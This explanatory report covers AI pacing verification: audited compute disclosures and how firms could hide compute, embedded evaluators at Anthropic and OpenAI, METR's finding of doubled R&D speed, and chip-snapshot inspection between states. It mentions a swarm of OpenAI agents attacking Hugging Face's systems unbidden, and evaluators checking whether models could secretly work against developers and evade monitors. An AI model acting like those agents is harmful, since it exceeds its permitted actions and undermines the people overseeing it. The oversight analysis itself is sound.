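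The policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspects that Anthropic has already given METR equivalent scores for a report whose public version is redacted, though he has no inside knowledge. He also argues that the scores can't be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI chose to publish its own. That doesn't follow for every company, because the harm from revealing a score depends on the score itself and on what rivals already believe. If Calvin is right about the report, Anthropic has already calculated its scores and could release them once the quiet period ends.

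## Audited disclosure of how companies use their compute

A pretraining score doesn't measure gains from post-training or from letting a model reason for longer, but both use compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, which are independently audited reports of how they divide their compute between research, customers and other uses. A company could use these reports to show its rivals that it was keeping to a limit on capabilities research.

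*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs an audited record of how companies use their compute. Suppose companies A and B promise to wait several months before using new models internally. An auditor would have to know what all of A's chips were doing, because A could run its new model on chips that nobody was watching. A company could evade a rule requiring approval for large training runs in the same way.

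### From a log to a published report

The process has six steps:

1. Log every workload. The company keeps a database of everything that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs also include the code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs that it started. An auditor could use these links to trace an experiment back to a coding agent.
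2. Convert the chips to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and 50,000 newer chips, each worth 2.5 H100s, and uses all the newer ones for capabilities research. That is 33% of its chips but 56% of its compute.
3. Classify the work. People and AI systems sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, experiments on algorithms, preparing data, and running models internally to help with any of these.
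4. Estimate idle compute. This includes spare machines, breakdowns and new racks that the company hasn't started using.
5. Publish the results. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. It would give the share of compute for each use, the chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute.
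6. Have an independent auditor verify the report.

The auditor has to check that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't using others that it can't see.

### An example disclosure

Dean and Larsen compare two example disclosures, one from a company developing AI at full speed and one from a company that has slowed down:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
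|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic reused for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic reused for training counts towards capabilities because a company can improve its next model by training it on the current model's conversations with customers. The capabilities total is therefore 66% without pacing and 20% with it, a cut of about 70%.

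The share of compute used to serve customers rises from 21% to 52%. If there is enough demand, the company could earn more from its existing models while it develops new ones more slowly. This makes the limit easier for a board to accept than a pause that leaves chips idle.

### How much time a cap might buy

On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very fast progress driven by AI that improves AI) by a year. They aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. They also think a year would probably be too short to prevent AI from taking over, so governments should use that time to adopt a more durable policy.

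A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Suppose a company's total compute doubles every year (an invented rate) and algorithmic efficiency triples, as in the earlier example. The effective compute for its capabilities research then grows sixfold a year. Cutting the research share from 66% to 15% divides that effective compute by 4.4, which takes about 10 months of growth to make up.

The delay would be longer if the cap also slowed the search for better algorithms, because experiments need compute. If efficiency only doubled each year, the company would be about 16 months late in reaching the level it had expected in one year, and about 20 months late in reaching the level it had expected in two years.

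Lifland's main reason for limiting all capabilities research instead of only large training runs is to avoid what he calls a software overhang. This builds up if researchers keep improving their methods while they wait to train. Capabilities could then jump when training resumes, and in the meantime rivals could steal the unused methods.

If AI sped up research enough for effective compute to grow 36-fold a year instead of sixfold, the delay from the same cut would shrink to 5 months. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) raises the related objection that a constant share provides most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak, although time would be more valuable later, when the risks are higher and AI can help more with safety research.

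Companies could also prepare for a cap by generating large amounts of training data before it starts. A cap announced in November for January would give them two months to do so.

### Separating capabilities research from safety research

Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it makes models at all more capable, even when it also makes them safer. They admit they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. For example, a technique for finding out why a model gives wrong answers might help engineers detect deception, but it might also help them train a more accurate model.

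Mislabeling capabilities research is one of the two forms of cheating that worry them most. It can happen without an outright lie, because if a team can get more chips by describing its work as safety research, its managers will tend to see the safety benefits of borderline projects.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets out requirements for such a definition. Cutting the compute it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel or adjust their work to fall outside the definition. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

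Westover and Sheffield would rather have a definition of capabilities research that includes some harmless work than one that leaves out work that speeds up progress. They would largely ignore activities that use little compute. The simplest definition would count everything a company does, but then a company would get no credit for moving compute to safety research or customers. They value customer access partly because it spreads information about what the models can do.

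The random project descriptions would help to expose large-scale mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute classified as non-capabilities work were going to capabilities research, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If the proportion were 2%, the chance would fall to 45%. But readers could recognise a mislabelled project only if its description were honest and detailed enough.

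The August proposal from the AI Futures Project avoids some of these judgements by having companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company would use at least 70% of its compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research. If it used the safety compute for capabilities research, it would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

This arrangement leaves 5% for capabilities research. The August paper assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% would, for an effective total of 10%. However, a company might not use its best methods in safety experiments if publication would reveal them, and the research would then be less relevant to its strongest models. The paper therefore suggests starting with a 5% minimum for safety and allowing some exceptions to publication.

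### Compute outside the books

Dean and Larsen's other main worry about cheating is that a company could use compute outside the company. A could pay another firm to generate training data for it. A's database would be complete and accurate, but the work would appear in it only when A trained on the data. Under the August proposal, companies would promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

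Lifland points out that A could also use a rival's public model for its research, or have its own customer-facing model do research for an outsider who passes the results back. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company isn't doing such things. A manager who knew otherwise would then find it harder to claim that the report was technically accurate.

Some categories of compute use inside the company also give it room to hide work. In the example, 7% of compute is listed as idle, but A could be using some of it. Zero data retention, under which a company keeps no copy of a customer's text, is another weak point. The log then contains the number of tokens but no transcript, so an auditor can't read the exchange to check whether the customer was really one of A's own research teams.

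An auditor could compare the log with chip purchases, leases and electricity bills. Sensors may eventually help too. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, detected hidden training from the current a chip drew. But an auditor can't determine from bills or sensors whether a training job served safety or capabilities research.

### What a 6% error would allow

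Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. Their summary of this claim doesn't specify what the 6% is a percentage of, and the answer matters a lot to a company at the 15% cap:

| Meaning of the 6% | True share for capabilities research | Amount over the cap |
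|---|---|---|
| 6% of the company's total compute | Up to 21% | 40% |
| 6% of its reported capabilities compute | Up to 15.9% | 6% |

The first meaning is the safer one to plan for, because the disclosures express every use as a share of total compute.

For a company with 500,000 chips like those in the earlier training example, 6% of the total is 30,000 chips. Those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the American reporting threshold, in about 96 days. Under the second meaning, the company could hide only 4,500 chips, and the same run would take 21 months. Both times assume the company could put all the hidden compute into one run. In practice, some of the error would come from honest mistakes scattered across thousands of jobs.

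Even the larger error would leave most of the slowdown in place. In the sixfold-growth calculation, a true share of 21% instead of 15% would shorten the delay from about 10 months to just under 8. The hidden run would affect the trust between A and B more than the overall pace.

### Who would audit, and the cost of a false report

Lifland wants third-party auditors, ideally with government support. The August proposal would give these auditors access much like that of privileged employees. A credible audit would probably need accountants to match chip purchases to payments, and people who understand AI research to judge whether an experiment is likely to produce a better model.

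If A chose and paid its own auditor, the auditor would have a reason to accept A's more generous classifications. A regulator could reduce this conflict by assigning auditors to companies. An auditor that also worked for B could expose A's trade secrets to B, since the log contains A's code and datasets. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* includes trade secrets among the legal risks companies would have to manage.

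As a first step, Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, which would bring false reports under that law's $1 million maximum penalty. If A published 26 false reports in a year and a court counted each one separately, the fines could reach $26 million. At an invented rental price of $2 per chip per hour, running the 30,000 hidden chips for a year would cost about $526 million, so the fines would add about 5% to the cost of cheating.

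Dean and Larsen recognise that this channel is weak and want to move soon to one "with real liability", such as financial disclosures or direct regulation. Financial disclosures carry a risk of investor lawsuits and also put executives at personal risk. In the United States, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify its quarterly and annual reports, and either can go to prison for up to 20 years for wilfully certifying a false report.

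This threat has limits. Prosecutors would have to prove the executive knew about the falsehood, and A's managers might hide the extra research from their own leadership. Quarterly financial reports would also be slower than fortnightly disclosures. But Dean and Larsen expect liability to make executives and directors check the figures for themselves, to be sure they weren't signing a lie.

Under the August proposal, governments might be able to rely on whistleblower protections and staff interviews instead of a full audit if the penalties were harsh enough. This would be cheaper and reveal fewer secrets, but it would work only if the people who knew about the hidden work were willing to talk.

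### Rising capability at a flat share

The main objection to the proposal is that a company can report the same share every two weeks while its models become much more capable. If A doubles its number of chips, 15% of its compute supports twice as much research. Better algorithms also let A do more with each chip. In the sixfold-growth example, A would report 15% throughout the year, but that share would support six times as much research by the end.

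*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (2026) recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for internal research. A fixed total would stop A from expanding its research by buying more chips, but not by improving its algorithms. The August proposal would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the required shares if progress were too fast. Auditors would need to see tests of internal models as well as public ones.

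A compute disclosure also might not have revealed that model to B. If A had 500,000 chips and a 15% cap on capabilities research, it could use 75,000 chips for that research and finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 39 days. Its reports from March to September could be accurate without revealing that it had trained a stronger model.

If A exceeded the cap, B would find out much sooner. The excess would appear in a report within two weeks, plus the time the auditor needed. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agreement could survive a lag of six months, which is far longer. The disclosures would therefore suit a promise to limit research effort much better than they suit A's actual promise not to train a stronger model.

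### Disagreement over the cap

Some critics accept the idea of moving compute but disagree about when to do it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that governments first define when automated AI research would become severely risky. Governments would then encourage companies that pass that threshold to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. Fist and his colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and they want policies that do little harm if the risks never appear.

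Their argument is stronger against an immediate cap than against disclosure. Companies would need time to build the logs and test the audits before anyone could enforce a limit. Governments could also more easily set a sensible threshold if they knew how much compute companies were already using for automated research.

The AI Futures Project claimed in August that the US government could already require companies to slow down. A reader of its blog objected that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation and that Congress would take too long to pass one that does. If the reader is right, a mandatory cap from January 2027 is unrealistic. A company could still publish its own figures and set its own cap, although a joint cap would face the antitrust problems described earlier.

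Another common objection is that China would overtake American companies if they slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind, less than the year's delay that Larsen and Dean expect from their cap. But Chinese developers would slow down too, because they benefit from following closely, for example by training on American models' answers. Without this help, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

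ChinaTalk argues, in part, that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the previous step's compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than the share suggests. The cut from 66% to 15% amounts to losing just over two doublings of compute. This is reassuring for Americans worried about China, but it also limits how much a cap can slow anyone down.

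## Outside evaluators inside AI companies and pledges to slow down

An audited compute disclosure needs an auditor with access to a company's logs, code and staff. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside researchers some of this access, though mainly to judge safety rather than to count chips. Anthropic also postponed a large training run without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

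### The pledges of 2026

The employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. The signatories included senior people at rival companies, among them Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, but they didn't promise to slow down. On 4 September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to jointly negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify.

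Eight days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which nobody had asked them to do. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, who are independent outside assessors with access close to that of an employee.
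2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone. Amodei considers it the key to verifying any pacing commitment, because the evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its promises as well as whether its models were safe. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same day to match Anthropic's commitment.

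On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their successors without human help), and pacing the frontier. A law would make the evaluators harder to remove, since a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement when the findings become awkward.

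According to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, Anthropic will test a 14-day wait before it uses a new advanced model to improve later ones. Amodei also wants the law to require a pause of 60 to 90 days, presumably of the same kind.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's embedded evaluators come from the non-profit METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

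METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that METR may also tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

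This is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish without permission. In the lowest tier, organisations such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish the results.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. METR goes further and accepts no payment for its evaluations. Donations fund it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it access to models and free tokens. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves a subtler one, because METR can't do this work if companies stop inviting it in.

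The evaluators are supposed to assess training processes as well as finished models, so they should see unreleased models. They are less certain to see plans for future training runs, because Anthropic's risk assessors may not know the company's full training schedule, and METR's access is comparable to theirs.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI first tried a smaller version from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several flaws, and OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers weren't free to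 disclose any redactions.

In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research investigates whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It can examine selected unreleased models.
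- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and assesses its monitoring.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access" and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential information, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The team can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

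Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned a hidden model over lunch. If OpenAI refused to confirm something, Apollo could at least disclose the refusal.

| | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Apollo's team at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
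| Size | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | No published end date | Four months |
| Access | Broadly like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and staff |
| What the company can redact | A few narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Can evaluators disclose that there were redactions? | Yes | Yes |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that these terms fall well short of the access Altman promised. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo can interview. OpenAI also admits in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions it lists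 come largely from the companies' own announcements.)

Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, reaches a similar verdict in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge. He regards Goodfire's role as close to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company. In OpenAI's defence, METR sets its own priorities within the run it examines, and a narrow study can be thorough. But if OpenAI chooses the run, the evaluators may never learn about others.

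A small team can make only limited use of even generous access. METR staff and a colleague had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

### What METR learned about Anthropic's pace

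The most informative result so far comes from a separate METR study at Anthropic, which began before the embedded team was in place. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

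The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and test results for internal models. They also saw the company's forecasts for future models, and so learned some of its plans.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many capability tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when every developer's models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster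 than it was.

Much of the evidence comes from models that the public couldn't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, August–September and September–October respectively. When METR published its report on 5 November, Model 2 was three to four months old and Model 4 was at most about two. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump.

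Watching Anthropic's compute wouldn't have revealed the change either. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It also saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, although its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

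Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it has over the embedded team's reports. METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and concedes that readers must rely on its judgement more than they should. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster.

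METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up research significantly but had less than doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

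The public statement wasn't false, but it didn't show how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but adds that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outside evaluators can add to a company's own disclosure, as they did here, when the public learned in November about a doubt that Anthropic had written down in August.

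### Anthropic's index of research automation

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

The index measures who leads the work, while METR estimates how fast the models improve. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did everything else at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long as before. Research would then go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), well short of double.

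If METR's estimate is right, most of the speed-up must come from work that people lead with AI's help, or from causes other than AI. Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that AI sped up their research mainly by assisting them and made few fully autonomous contributions.

Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That could be true even if progress only doubled in speed, because AI might make a little over half of the work 12 times faster and leave the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR found these answers hard to interpret.

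For a rival, the index is at best an early warning. A jump from 1% to 26% in six months suggests something important has changed inside the company, but it doesn't show how capable the company's best model is. Other developers would probably also define "leads" differently, so their percentages wouldn't be comparable.

### The six-week delay

In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to projects such as alignment. It may extend the delay if the safety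 work isn't going well enough in January.

Outsiders can confirm very little of this. They know that Anthropic hasn't released a model from the postponed run, but it wouldn't have released one by December anyway. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the original November date before announcing that it had missed that date. If late chips or a software problem had delayed a run, a company could make the same announcement and take credit for the delay.

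METR's embedded team could settle much of the question. It could ask for the training schedule as it stood in October, the internal messages about the change, and records of how the chips were used in November and December. By early December, METR did not appear to have published anything on the subject.

There are some reasons to believe Amodei. Hundreds of employees would probably know if the story were false. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, so a misleading statement about its plans could lead to investor lawsuits. Moving 100 skilled people is expensive too. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) made a similar point, that the delay was only one of several costly steps.

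The six-week delay may slow Anthropic by less than six weeks, because the company is continuing research and development on a smaller scale. Suppose the postponed run would take 90 days (an invented figure) and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Efficiency would improve by about 14% during the delay, so a run using the improved methods could reach the same result in 79 days and finish 31 days late instead of 42. If efficiency grew ninefold a year, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the model would be 22 days late.

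The transfer of staff should reduce this effect by slowing the search for better methods. But Anthropic can keep improving its existing models through post-training, as OpenAI did after GPT-4, so customers might not notice the delay.

UA.News reports that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring. This may matter more than the pretraining delay, since internal models seem to be causing much of the acceleration. The planned 14-day wait is also meant to limit internal use, but it looks short. Anthropic finished Models 2, 3 and 4 roughly a month or two apart, and its researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be a much stronger limit, because a model's successor would often be finished by the time researchers could use it.

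The delay is also a weak signal to other developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company stops because it can see that its rival has stopped for good. Anthropic has announced plans to restart in January, and it disclosed the delay only at the end of the month the run was due to begin. OpenAI has little reason to slow down in response, except perhaps to avoid looking less careful.

### The White House Accord

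The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, has four layers: internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. NDTV Profit's report on the signing described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. On 3 December, the government and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) lists:

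| Layer | What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for monitoring models' alignment, so that they don't access computer systems in unexpected ways | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire an auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
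| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies at the meeting were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. None of the deadlines requires them to tell one another anything. The controls concern how models behave, so a developer could meet every deadline while secretly training a much stronger model, as long as that model stayed out of systems it wasn't supposed to enter. The auditor might find out about the model, but the milestones don't require anyone to report it outside the company.

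OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of its commitment under the accord. These assessors examine particular models and safeguards for a limited time, which shows that outside assessment can match such a commitment only loosely.

### What reaches a rival

Rivals, like everyone else, learn from the evaluators' published reports. OpenAI could learn from METR's November report that Anthropic had trained three further models, that its progress had probably doubled in speed, and that compute wasn't the reason. The report's redactions covered how Anthropic had done it. Withholding this seems sensible, because in the race models revealing methods helps a laggard catch up. But a rival that reads about the doubling may still decide to speed up its own work.

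If A had hosted a team like METR's in March, the evaluators would probably have heard about the new model within weeks. Under Anthropic's terms as reported, a company can't redact the existence of a model, so the evaluators could have warned B. Under OpenAI's terms, their ability to warn B would have depended on whether the model fell within the scope of their work and whether they could document it. Neither arrangement appears to set a deadline for a warning. METR's study of Anthropic's pace took 12 weeks from its first day to publication, close to the longest lag that the agreement between A and B could survive at a discount factor of 0.8.

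METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in theory tell each company whether the other was keeping a promise without revealing anything else. The companies would first have to make a specific promise for METR to check, and antitrust law makes that risky. Both companies would also have to trust METR with their secrets. The Straits Times cites an earlier Reuters report that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals.

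The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could help by setting common terms for access, redaction and the speed of publication. Each company now writes its own terms, and OpenAI's vary by assessor. But if the companies run the body, they may agree only to terms that the most secretive one will accept.

### Too weak, self-serving or unwise

Those who think the pledges are too weak can cite the AI Futures Project, which in August defined pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. Embedded evaluators don't affect that timing, and a delay at one company does so only until another American company reaches the same level. The project suggested starting with regulation in the United States, although its longer-term plan had put international coordination first. Six weeks is also very little compared with the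 year the project hopes to gain from a compute cap.

Amodei would agree with part of this. He also wants legislation, and he presents the evaluators as a way to verify limits that don't yet exist. Companies can set up that verification before a law passes, and METR's work has already shown that limits may be needed more urgently than the public thought. The weakness is that Anthropic can choose how long it delays, and no outside body decides whether its models are safe enough for training to resume.

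The second charge is that Anthropic's proposals serve its own interests. Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has drawn accusations of hype and regulatory capture against the company, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has made a similar complaint about the industry's request for an antitrust exemption. Mandatory audits and licensed testers would burden a start-up more than Anthropic. A slowdown would also suit a company that was already one of the leading developers, and Amodei's warnings about the power of AI came shortly before Anthropic sold shares.

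Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but this is his own account and is hard to test. The METR study is better evidence, because Anthropic let outsiders read a private report and publish a conclusion less reassuring than its own public one. Anthropic's motives may well be mixed, as McCandlish's explanation of the redactions suggests. Lawmakers could avoid burdening small companies by applying the rules only to developers above a certain size, as California does for its internal-use reports.

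Others object that slowing down would help China. The Indian Express names Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among those who disagreed with Amodei's call. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers didn't slow down as well, a six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of such a lead, and four such delays could use up nearly all of a six-month lead.

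Amodei accepts much of the premise. He opposes a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would keep export controls on chips while seeking a safety agreement with China. He also argues that the United States could keep its lead during a coordinated slowdown, though he gives no guarantee that China would take part. Part of the current delay is meant to protect that lead, since a thief who copied the weights of Anthropic's next model could eliminate months of that lead in a day.

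## Detecting undeclared AI training between rival states

The safety agreement with China that Amodei wants would be the hardest to verify. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, neither would let the other's auditors inspect its data centres, read its code or question its engineers at will. Each controls its own companies, employs skilled hackers and might gain a great deal by cheating.

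*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks for inspectors: checking what a country's declared data centres are doing, and making sure that it has no large undeclared ones. A government that wants to cheat will pick whichever route is easier, so strict monitoring of declared sites achieves little if the government can hide another site.

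### Reconstructing a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check declared chips without handing the model to a foreign government. It has three parts:

1. Each chip keeps a record. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's calculations, the chip's built-in software copies the piece of the model that the chip is holding. The owner stores the copy, and the chip stores a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. The timing is random because an owner who knew when to expect a snapshot could swap in a harmless model just beforehand.
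2. The owner keeps a history of the training run, including the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints (full copies of the unfinished model). Inspectors take a snapshot from a chip and ask for the history that produced it. They then choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeat the training between them. If the result isn't close to the later checkpoint, the history is false. It never matches exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences.
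3. Governments keep a directory of who owns each chip, so that inspectors can choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers and look for signs of tampering.

Once inspectors have a true history, they can calculate how much compute was used, examine the training data and test the finished model. The scheme could therefore support limits on capabilities as well as on compute.

Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. Shavit imagines a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. A 30-day training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 1,300 of them. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of those chips within 30 days of the run's end, inspectors would have to examine about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors could do the job. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA),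 which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The number of inspectors needed grows with the world's stock of chips and falls as the size of the forbidden run increases. With 100 million chips, the same search would need more than 2,000 inspectors, but a search for runs of 10^26 FLOP would need only about 230. The 90% figure also applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot from before the model crossed the limit doesn't show a violation. To address this, Shavit proposes that inspectors look for runs well below the real limit.

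A 90-day training run discovered 30 days after it ended would have stayed hidden for four months. In the earlier repeated-game example, an agreement could hold despite that lag at a discount factor of 0.9 but not at 0.8.

### How much training to repeat

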